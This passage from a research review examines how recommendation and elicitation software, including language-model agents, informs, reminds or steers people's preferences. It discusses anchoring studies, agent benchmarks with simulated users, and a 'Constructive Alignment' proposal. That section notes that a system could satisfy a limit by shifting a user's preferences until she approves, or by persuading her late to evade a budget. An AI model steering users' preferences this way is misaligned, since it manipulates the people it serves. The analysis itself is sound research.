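Such effects do not always appear outside the laboratory. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (2022) reports a large field experiment on a working flight-comparison site. The researchers added a decoy to the flights recommended at the top of the results and found no sign that it made the better flight more popular. This may be because travellers already know how they feel about fares and departure times. The experiment tested only decoys, so it provides little evidence about tools that leave attributes out.

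### Predicted ratings

Many websites tell people how much they will probably like something, then ask them to rate it. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether the prediction affects the rating. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most saw a predicted rating of 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers had made up.

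| Predicted rating | Average rating if people saw it before the episode | Average rating if they saw it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after watching. A prediction seen only afterwards cannot have changed how much people enjoyed the episode while watching, so it must have affected how they remembered their enjoyment or how they turned it into a score.

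Other participants saw the same predictions before the episode, but the researchers told them the system was an early version still being tested. For them, the gap between the high and low groups was 0.25 points instead of 0.70. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people respond to how reliable the system seems, not just to the number. This would make the effect more reasonable than the effect of a social security number on the price people offer for a keyboard. However, with only about 30 people in each group, the fall from 0.70 to 0.25 could be due to chance.

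The second experiment used a real recommendation system. Each of 197 people watched a programme that was new to them, and the researchers showed them the system's true prediction of their rating, a prediction 1.5 points higher or lower, or no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised prediction rated their programme 0.40 points above the true prediction, while those who saw the lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. Showing the true prediction had no effect compared with showing none.

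In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers distorted some predictions by up to 1.5 points in either direction. Ratings moved by about 0.35 points for each point of distortion.

If seeing a predicted rating pulls people's own ratings toward it, this is a problem for a modeller who treats those ratings as independent evidence of taste. Suppose a person would rate a joke 3 without seeing a prediction, but the system shows her a prediction of 4 and she rates it 3.35. The system then records a rating that is 0.35 points too high and measures its own error as 0.65 points instead of 1, so it looks more accurate than it is.

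The modeller could try to subtract the effect afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) describes this approach as very problematic, probably because the effect differs so much between people and between items. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Preventing the problem when collecting ratings seems to work better, since some ways of displaying predictions influence people less.

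None of these experiments tested whether the predictions changed what people wanted later. Someone who gave the comedy an extra half point because of a high prediction might be no more likely to watch the next episode.

### Informed, reminded or steered

Suppose the flat-hunter prefers the bus-stop flat until a website shows her a noise map, and then prefers the courtyard flat. The map may have informed her about the flats. It may have reminded her of something she already cared about but was not considering. Or it may have steered her, by making her give quiet more weight than she otherwise would.

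In the additive formula, information changes an option's scores, a reminder brings an attribute back into the sum, and steering changes a weight. All three can produce the same result. Suppose that after seeing the map she puts a weight of 0.55 on cheapness and 0.45 on quiet. The bus-stop flat still scores 0.9 on cheapness and 0.2 on quiet, and the courtyard flat still scores 0.5 and 0.8.

| What the map did | Her state of mind before | Bus stop and courtyard before | Bus stop and courtyard after |
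|---|---|---|---|
| Informed her | She thought the bus-stop flat scored 0.6 for quiet | 0.77 and 0.64 | 0.59 and 0.64 |
| Reminded her | She was not thinking about noise | 0.50 and 0.28 | 0.59 and 0.64 |
| Steered her | Her weight on quiet was 0.30 | 0.69 and 0.59 | 0.59 and 0.64 |

Her choices before and after the map are the same in every row, so we cannot tell from them which of the three happened. More than one can happen at once. For example, if a tool includes a question about noise, she may reasonably infer that noise is often a problem in the area and also start to dwell on it.

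### Suggestions from software

Several studies published in 2026 examined people who tell software what they want and receive suggestions as they do so. *Elicitive User Interfaces* reports on 12 people who used such software in 36 sessions to make interactive pages for learning, writing and planning. The software displayed 330 marks on the screen, such as questions or choices of layout, and participants acted on 42% of them. When they expressed a preference at a mark, they chose one of the displayed alternatives 79% of the time. They attributed 63% of their rated preferences to seeing a mark.

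One participant said she would probably have been satisfied with the original page if she had not seen the alternatives. The marks may have helped her notice what she wanted, or they may have created a wish she would have been no worse off without. The study had no comparison group that worked without marks, so it cannot show how many of these preferences people would have formed anyway.

The researchers also found no preferences for particular layouts that carried over from one session to the next, though they had only six comparable pairs of choices. Participants were more consistent about how they liked the software to ask them things. Three of them used it for another three or four days, and some of these preferences settled quickly, but three people are too few to generalise from.

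*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) compared two ways of revising text with a language model. Sixteen people revised text once by typing instructions and once with the help of sliders. To make the sliders, the program generated several drafts and found the main ways their style varied. Writers found the sliders less demanding and felt about equally successful with both methods. Fifteen of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes themselves. That is good evidence that the sliders suggested new ideas, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have thought of.

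The strongest of these studies is *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), in which Popowski, Wu and colleagues randomly divided 400 people into two groups. Everyone first described a social media feed they would like. One group then answered a language model's questions about the purpose of the feed, its topics and the qualities they wanted in posts. The control group wrote a second description using written instructions that covered similar points. Each person then saw the feeds produced by their two descriptions side by side, without labels, and rated the top 20 posts in each.

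| | Interview | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the first feed | 29% | 28% |

The difference between the groups was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.028). People who did the interview liked 56% of the posts in their second feed and 50% in their first. Some may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

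Many of the improvements that Popowski and colleagues describe seem to come from reminders. One person asked for sports news, and when the interviewer asked which leagues, she named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. She later complained that her first feed was mostly about soccer. Another wanted news about "my community" and had to explain that this meant north-east Ohio. Both people presumably knew these things already and had left them out.

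Other answers are harder to classify. Popowski and colleagues say that participants often adopted, edited or reacted against the interviewer's suggestions, and that some copied them word for word, but they do not report how often each happened. They also found that people sometimes answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and the system then filtered out posts based on those answers. Some participants who preferred their first feed complained that the second was repetitive.

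The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. They rated the posts in their first feed lower than the control group did, although everyone had described that feed before being assigned to a group. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people became more exacting by thinking about what they wanted. If so, the interview changed people's standards as well as helping to express them. But people saw both feeds together, so the first may have looked worse only because the second was better. Asking people to rate the first feed after the interview, but before they saw the second, would separate these explanations.

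### Data that would tell the readings apart

Popowski and colleagues randomly assigned people to an interview or to written instructions, but did not systematically vary the suggestions. Their results can therefore show that the interview helped, but not whether different suggestions would have led the same people to want something else.

A more direct test would use two interviewers, each with a different group of people. One might suggest depth and reliable sources, and the other humour and local news. After the first round, everyone would hear the other interviewer's suggestions and use both kinds of feed for a few weeks. If the interviews had only informed or reminded people, the two groups should end up wanting similar feeds, because they would have the same facts and considerations in mind. A lasting difference between the groups would be evidence that the interviewers had steered them.

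It would help to tell half the participants that a coin toss had determined which suggestions they saw. That group would then have no reason to treat a suggestion as a recommendation. Any effect that disappeared in that group would have depended on people taking suggestions as recommendations, and any that remained would need another explanation.

Researchers could distinguish information from reminders by recording what people believed about the options beforehand and looking at their past choices. Someone who has scrolled past soccer for years already had a preference that the interviewer could remind her of. If someone's beliefs changed but their past choices showed no sign of the preference, they more likely learned something new. This would not work well for unfamiliar options, because there would be no past choices to check.

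### The earlier, the later or the informed preference

If a noise map informed or reminded the flat-hunter, most people would say her later preference should count. Her earlier one rested on a false belief or left out something she cared about. But even a true reminder can be one-sided if an agent keeps mentioning the quiet and never the rent.

Steering is more controversial. For example, an agent might talk so much about sleep that the flat-hunter's weight on quiet rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which puts the courtyard flat ahead of the bus-stop flat.

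One argument for using her earlier weights is that the agent then cannot succeed by changing her taste to suit the flats he has to let. But using them would also rule out changes she later has good reason to welcome, such as those that come from living somewhere new.

One reason to judge by her later weights is that she will be living in the flat. But if the agent had talked about saving money instead, she might have kept her original weights and been content living above the bus stop. Each approach would have served her well by the preferences it produced, so we can't use her later preferences to decide which approach the agent should have taken.

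A third possibility is to ask what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had tried both flats. This works well on the discovery view, because there is a single answer to find. But if the order in which she tried the flats would permanently affect her ranking, she could have several informed preferences, and someone would still have to choose which of those preferences to use.

The same problem arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Kanwal and Tran describe work by Carroll and colleagues showing that common training methods already favour preferences from particular times. Systems that learn by imitating people favour the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations. Systems trained on people's ratings favour later judgements, and many recommendation systems favour whatever holds people's attention now. Carroll and colleagues considered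 a cautious rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that such a system would often do nothing.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran propose an alternative they call Constructive Alignment. They do not say that the earlier, later or informed preference should always win. Instead, they would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her along the way. They suggest five:

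- Her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
- At the end of the period, she should not look back on what happened and reject it.
- The system should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

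The second limit uses her later preferences, so a system could satisfy it by changing her until she approved. The third is meant to prevent this. At each time t, it measures the gap

Δ(t) = d(average preferences with the system, average preferences without it)

where d is some measure of distance. The gap must stay below a set maximum at all times, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget.

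This formula counts a lasting change in preference more heavily the earlier it happens. Suppose that the flat-hunter's weight on quiet would have stayed at 0.30 for six weeks without the agent. If he raises it to 0.42 in the first week and it stays there, the gaps add up to 0.72. If he waits until the sixth week, they add up to only 0.12. An agent trying to stay within the budget would therefore do best to wait until the day she signs to persuade her. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum gap as a limit on speed, but it still allows him to make the largest permitted change all at once.

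Comparing averages can also miss large effects. If his sales talk were equally likely to leave her with a weight of 0.10 or 0.50, the average would still be 0.30 and the measured gap would be zero. A modeller could fix these faults by comparing the full range of outcomes and limiting the change from one week to the next. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a starting point and do not specify the distance measure or the limits.

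Deciding what to compare the system with is harder. Without the agent, the flat-hunter would still have talked to friends and read advertisements, which might have influenced her just as much. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison depends on the setting, and suggest that for educational software it might be a human tutor. But the choice of comparison largely determines which changes count as the system's influence, and nobody can observe what the flat-hunter would have wanted without the system.

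Some good and bad influences also count equally against the limits. Because the model keeps beliefs separate from preferences, telling her about the night buses need not use any of the budget. But an agent who helps her develop a lasting love of quiet could use as much of the budget as one who frightens her about noise. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the framework needs further moral judgements about which changes are improvements. They also admit that comparing a system with no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because respecting that person's agency may then require trying to change those preferences.

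## Which models serve people better, and how they are tested

A letting agent could buy software that estimates one fixed set of weights for each tenant, or software that lets a tenant's list of standards grow as she looks at flats. He would want to know which predicts tenants' choices better, and which leads them to flats they are glad to have. Researchers can test both, but two of the most common tests are biased towards fixed weights.

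### Predicting choices and recovering weights

The usual test is to hide some of a person's choices, fit a model to the others, and count how many of the hidden choices it predicts correctly. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) applies this test to software that interviews people with open-ended questions. After the interview, a language model predicts the person's decisions on new examples. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines a language model with a Bayesian model of the person's preferences. Given the same questions and answers, the combination predicted preferences better than the language model did alone.

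The hidden choices usually come from the same session as the others and take the same form. A model that ignores the setting then predicts them just as well as one that includes it, because the setting never changes. Suppose the flat-hunter gives quiet less weight when she names a rent than when she chooses between flats. A model with separate weights for the two tasks describes her better, but it has more weights to estimate from the same answers. If all the hidden answers are choices, the separate weights don't improve its predictions. A modeller can make the test fairer by hiding answers from a later week or to a different kind of question.

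A model can predict a person's choices well even if she had no preference beforehand. Suppose an estate agent shows a woman twenty pairs of flats, always with the quieter one first. She has no view about noise and takes whichever flat she sees first. A model fitted to fifteen of her choices will put a large weight on quiet and predict the other five perfectly. If the agent then tosses a coin to decide the order, the same model will be right only about half the time.

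Poor predictions also don't prove that she had no preference. In the earlier example, the person with stable utilities of 0.69 and 0.59 picks the better flat 73% of the time. Even a model given her exact utilities would get more than a quarter of these choices wrong.

Researchers can get round this uncertainty by simulating users with known preferences, having them answer the program's questions, and checking whether it finds those preferences. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) reports such a test of FlatFinder, a student housing website on which Viappiani, Faltings and Pu tried out the suggestions described earlier. When simulated users had six preferences over nine attributes, the best method of choosing suggestions uncovered 67% of the preferences, compared with 12% for random suggestions.

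The simulated users revealed a hidden preference whenever they saw an option that would rank first if the program took that preference into account. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu had designed their suggestions for people who behave this way, so they also tested them on real students. Among 63 active users of the website, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences during the search, compared with 0.64 for those who did not. This supports the rule about when people reveal preferences, although people who state more preferences do not necessarily find a better flat.

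Recovery tests check whether a program can recover the preference weights of a simulated user. They suit fixed-utility models because they assume those weights are fixed. If a person's standards form as she looks at options, there is no complete set of standards at the start for the program to find. The test is still a sensible check on the software, since a program that fails with a simulated user who fits its assumptions is unlikely to succeed with a real tenant.

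### Asking again, shuffling the order and showing everything

To find out whether a preference lasts, a researcher can repeat the same question both on the same day and weeks later, then compare how often the answers change. The same-day repeats are needed to measure random error, which alone makes the person who picks the bus-stop flat 73% of the time contradict herself in 39% of cases, even an hour apart. If her taste has reversed by the sixth week, so that she picks the courtyard flat 73% of the time, her early and late answers will differ in 61% of cases. This method assumes that people don't simply remember what they said.

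Few studies of software that helps people form preferences include such repeats. *Elicitive User Interfaces* comes closest, since the three people mentioned earlier used its software over several days. Some of their preferences about how the software should consult them settled quickly, but others depended on the task. For instance, whether they wanted to react to a rough sketch depended on what was being sketched.

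The researchers also tried to predict from each person's history whether she would respond to a mark on the screen. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Always guessing 50% gives a score of 0.25. The predictions for the three people scored 0.25, 0.16 and 0.26, so for two of them, using their past behaviour was no better than always guessing 50%. Their history was more informative about how they felt about the marks.

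Shuffling the options protects against a different error. If every tenant sees the courtyard flat first, researchers can't tell whether tenants like the courtyard or just like whatever they see first. A random order removes this bias from the average, but the average can also hide a real effect of order on what people want. Researchers can detect that effect only by comparing people who saw different flats first.

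FlatFinder's designers also used a test that is common in marketing research. They had 40 students search for a flat with one version of the tool and then try to find a better flat with another version. Finally, the students looked through all 100 flats in detail and chose the best. In this test, a switch to a different flat at this last stage counts as a failure of the tool.

This test is attractive because a real person decides what counts as success. However, it assumes that browsing the full list reveals her preference without changing it. On the emergence view, the list may give her a new standard that leads her to switch, even if the tool found the best flat by her earlier standards. A tool can also score well by influencing her. If it asks only about rent, and she keeps giving rent extra weight while she browses, she will keep the flat it found. Choosing the flat may also make her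 like it a little more.

A comparison group would help here. These students would browse the full list in random order without using the tool first. If they tended to prefer different flats from the students who had used it, the tool would have affected what students wanted as well as what they found.

### Shoppers who need examples

CoPref, the model of a shopper whose list of attributes grows, rests partly on the study mentioned earlier, in which 25 people imagined buying a sweater. When they asked for examples, they stated a preference after seeing them in 85% of cases, compared with 75% when they asked for an explanation.

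Saracay and colleagues call such a preference "unlocked", meaning that the person typed something into the box. They didn't check whether people would give the same answer a week later or pick a sweater that matched it. They also didn't test asking a second time without giving help, so some people might have answered anyway once pressed. On the other hand, the measure leaves out people who looked at the examples and decided that they didn't care about the feature, which can be a settled opinion. The participants were mostly young, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

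The study is good evidence that people want different kinds of help with different features, but it provides little evidence of how firm the resulting preferences are.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a set of tests in which software agents shop for simulated CoPref users. CoShop has 100 users each for clothes, films and books, and each user's target is a product that a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent can talk to the user for up to five turns. It then searches the catalogue, which for clothes holds about 37,600 items, and recommends five. The user picks one, judging only by the features they have formed a view on. The table shows how often users ended up with their target.

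| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Share of her preferences formed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |

No model scored above 56% in any of the three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores average 27.6%, the figure mentioned earlier, compared with 94.3% when it had the full list of preferences. Newer models have appeared since, including some in the planning study discussed below, so current software may do better.

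The models' instructions summarised the theory that some features need explaining, but the typical conversation with each model contained no explanations. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, users formed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and found their target 46% of the time instead of 36%.

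Preferences that users cannot state when asked account for only part of the difficulty. When Saracay and colleagues tested users who could answer a question about any feature, GPT-5.2 still found the target only 57.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the usual CoPref users. The scoring is also strict, since it counts a shopper's choice of a jumper nearly identical to the target as a failure.

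The rules that decide which features need an example or an explanation are rather artificial. Saracay and colleagues derived them from purchase histories. A user can answer questions about a feature if she chose it more often than its frequency in the catalogue would suggest. She needs examples if she chose it at about that rate, and an explanation if it is rare or she tended to avoid it. As a result, every simulated reader needs a technical explanation before she can have a preference about a book's author, although real readers often start with the author.

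### Preferences that change or appear along the way

*AcCoRD* gives simulated users four kinds of preference. The table shows an example of each, mostly from a scenario about buying protein powder. It also shows a score from 0 to 1 for how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models, satisfied each kind.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held but not mentioned | It must be gluten-free | 0.80 | 0.88 |
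| Flexible | She would like it to be free of genetically modified ingredients | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy | She wants strawberry, which is unavailable, and would settle for vanilla | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by information | A runner wants carbon-fibre plates once she hears of them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Even the best model satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Instructing the models to consider before each step whether there was anything to clarify with the user made little difference to the stronger ones, but it cut the share of travel tasks that the weakest model completed from 96% to 23%.

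The rows are hard to compare. An agent gets partial credit when it fails to satisfy a flexible preference, which raises the scores in that row. The researchers describe triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both areas, but in travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models did slightly worse on preferences that were impossible to satisfy than on triggered ones. Agents may satisfy triggered preferences by chance more often in travel, where each booking has only about 14 options, than in the shop, which has more than a million products.

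The scoring of triggered preferences is also questionable in principle, because it counts a preference whether or not anything triggered it. The simulated user reveals such a preference only if the agent mentions the relevant feature, and she deflects general questions, so asking them fails by design. If nobody tells the runner about carbon-fibre plates, she buys shoes without them and is content, but the agent still loses marks. This makes sense if she would have wanted the plates all along, as the discovery view holds, but on the emergence view the agent loses marks for not satisfying a preference she never had.

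### Showing plans to someone whose tastes are fixed

The simulated travellers in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* have fixed utilities, a limit the researchers acknowledge, but their requests describe those utilities badly. For example, one traveller's request excludes restaurants rated below 3.8, although she would accept a rating of 3.3 if meals cost under $30 on average. An agent can ask her questions or show her plans, up to ten responses in total, and then revise the request. Separate planning software uses the revised request to plan a trip.

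The researchers had one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, revise the same 88 requests in four ways. They scored each revision from 0 to 100 by how closely the trips it allowed matched the trips the traveller would accept.

| What the agent did | Match | Final trip acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Left the request as it was | 0.7 | 12% |
| Checked possible plans itself, without consulting her | 3.5 | 19% |
| Asked about her preferences | 5.3 | 22% |
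| Showed pairs of plans to test a guess about a trade-off | 12.3 | 26% |
| Showed single plans that broke the request | 15.0 | 35% |
| For comparison: the request plus one correct trade-off | 21.5 | 55% |

Showing the traveller single plans scored 9.7 points higher than asking questions, and the gap was 11.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When agents chose their own actions, most behaved more like the weaker methods. They spent about three-quarters of their actions asking questions or checking plans without the traveller, and about a tenth showing the traveller a plan.

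This result matters for the dispute about how preferences form because the traveller's utility was the same before and after she saw the plans. Saracay and colleagues also found that agents should show more examples and ask fewer questions, but the advantage of examples is not evidence that people construct their preferences. Someone with fixed tastes can also need examples, because a list of minimum requirements is a poor way to express a trade-off.

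The comparison slightly understates how useful questions are, because the simulated traveller's answers included no numbers or limits. Real travellers can often give specific limits, such as spending less than $30 on dinner.

The researchers checked their simulated traveller against 20 people, who chose between plans on behalf of travellers described to them. Their individual choices matched the simulation's 76% of the time. Because participants often disagreed with one another, no fixed answer could have scored much higher. But they were applying someone else's tastes, so the check could not test whether their own would have changed.

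### When to ask and when to show

In Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), *When and How to Ask*, 328 people read conversations in which someone wanted a recommendation, and chose the system reply they preferred. Some replies asked about an attribute, such as a film's genre, and others asked about particular items. The eight scenarios ranged from vague wishes to definite ones. People mostly preferred attribute questions when the wishes were vague, but item questions became more popular as the wishes became more definite. Only 21% thought attribute questions were enough in every situation, and 25% thought item questions were.

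Xia and colleagues then had annotators label about 2,000 moments in recorded conversations when the system needed to learn more about the person's tastes. The annotators favoured asking about both attributes and items 47% of the time, items alone 29% and attributes alone 24%. Attribute questions were again more common early on.

Neither exercise measured whether anyone ended up with a better film. Participants judged replies in conversations that other people had written, and a question can seem natural without being useful. For example, people may like an early question about genre mainly because a shop assistant would ask it.

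The travellers in the planning study had already submitted a detailed request, so they had passed the stage at which Xia and colleagues' participants preferred questions about attributes. This may explain why showing them plans helped from the first response. According to CoPref, whether to ask or show depends on the attribute as well as the stage. The agent might therefore begin by asking the flat-hunter about rent and size, which she can answer, and then take her to see a noisy flat and a quiet one instead of asking how much she minds noise. If she arrives with a detailed list of requirements, he could start with a flat that fails to meet one of them.

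### Simulated people and real ones

CoShop, *AcCoRD* and the planning study all use simulated people whose preferences follow rules the researchers set in advance. Such tests can show whether an agent copes with a given kind of person, but not how common that kind of person is. GPT-5.2's score on CoShop halved when simulated users who could answer any question were replaced with ones who sometimes needed an example or an explanation. The researchers' choice of rule for how preferences form therefore largely determines which agents score well.

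Simulated people behave differently from real ones even when their preferences are the same. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers in the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite and gave more information at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Telling a model to behave more like the human customers improved some of its habits but made it less realistic overall.

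Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

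Small differences between agents in simulated tests therefore mean little. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulations for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. For agents that help people form preferences, those people would need to bring decisions of their own, because someone playing a customer is given the customer's wishes on a card.

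Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *DiscoverLLM* by training a language model on simulated users whose wishes become more specific as they see suitable options. A user might first want a poem about an animal, then see one about a dog and realise that she wants hers to be about a pet. Until then, asking her what sort of animal she has in mind doesn't help. The training rewarded the model for each wish it helped a user discover. Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to help users explore.

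Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the experience at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the one with instructions. If each group had 25 people, these percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so the differences tell us little about which model is better. Some users of the trained model said it had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming, or complained that it deleted an idea they had only asked it to adjust.

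Kim and colleagues also read all 75 conversations to see whether people reversed their preferences, which their simulated users never do. They found a genuine reversal in only four. This supports the simplifying assumption, which CoPref also makes, that people keep a preference once they have formed it. But sessions averaged about 15 minutes, and the transcripts would not show a change of mind that someone didn't mention. The result may not hold for longer searches, such as six weeks of viewing flats.

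Researchers could also test each agent on several kinds of simulated people. Some would have fixed weights, some would still be learning their tastes, and others would respond to how the agent phrased its questions. An agent that did reasonably well with all of them would be a safer choice than one that did very well with only one, because nobody knows which kind the next tenant will be. Kim and colleagues did a little of this by varying the model that simulated the user and some of its settings. Their trained model still did best, but all the simulated users formed their preferences in the same basic way.

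### When fixed weights are enough

A model with fixed weights can serve someone well even if her weights change, as long as the changes don't alter the decision. In the two-flat example, the courtyard flat is better whenever the weight on cheapness is below 0.6. If the flat-hunter's weight drifts between 0.3 and 0.5 over six weeks, the recommendation stays the same. If it drifts between 0.5 and 0.7, the recommendation depends on the day she gives her answers.

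Fixed weights are most likely to be adequate when the person knows this kind of option well, the modeller has listed the attributes that matter to that person, and the model has learned from the same kind of decision it has to predict. A tenant moving for the fifth time in the same city and choosing from full listings meets these conditions fairly well. The conditions are easier to meet in forecasts for large groups, where individual changes of mind can cancel out. A simple model also needs fewer answers, which matters a lot when each answer requires an afternoon of viewing homes.

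The agent can check whether the model still predicts a client's choices. Suppose it gives each of the next five flats a 90% chance of acceptance, and she turns down three. If the model were right, she would reject three or more less than 1% of the time. Something is wrong, but the rejections alone don't show what. She may have become fussier, or the flats may smell of damp. To narrow it down, the agent can repeat some earlier questions, ask her to compare flats, and ask for her reasons.

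| What the agent notices | Model to try |
|---|---|
| She accepts fewer flats of every kind, but compares them as before | Fixed weights with an acceptance level that moves |
| Her comparisons change gradually over the weeks | Weights that move |
| She ranks flats differently when she names a rent than when she chooses | Separate weights for each kind of question |
| She gives a reason that is not on the list of attributes | A list of attributes that grows |
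| Her aims keep changing as she reacts to each option | A procedure that lets her revise her aims, such as the reference-point method |

Each alternative has a drawback. The second and third need more answers before they predict reliably, and the last may not produce a prediction. If a richer model predicts her answers from a later week no better than the simple one does, the agent may as well keep the simple one.

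Fixed weights are least suitable for open-ended design, where people may accept a suggestion without liking the result. Alvarez and Font (2020), in *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution*, added a preference model to a program for designing dungeon rooms in a computer game. Whenever a designer accepted one of the program's suggested rooms, the model treated it as her ideal and scored the other suggestions lower the further they were from it on a grid. It then used what it had learned to rank new suggestions.

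Fifteen students of game design made 105 rooms with the program, but accepted only 43 of its suggestions. They used the suggestions as an intermediate step between a first draft and a room they were satisfied with. The model was therefore learning from rooms that the students were about to change. The students' aims also shifted quickly as they tried different ideas, so what the model had learned from one room could be out of date by the next.

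Alvarez and Font only partly blame the designers' changing aims for the model's poor results. Each designer accepted about three suggestions on average, which left very little data to learn from. The scores also depended on how the designer had arranged the grid, so a room close to the ideal in one training session could be far from it in the next. A model of perfectly stable tastes might also have done poorly on the same data.

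They suggest that the program should sometimes recognise that a designer has changed direction, discard what it has learned, and start again. They also propose grouping past designers by the kind of rooms they made and building a stable model for each group. The program would then follow a designer as she moved between groups, instead of retraining a single model to keep up with her. A letting agency with records of past tenants could similarly treat a client who starts asking about noise as having joined the tenants who chose quiet flats. This would help only if earlier tenants had wanted the same things and the agency had recorded why they chose their flats.
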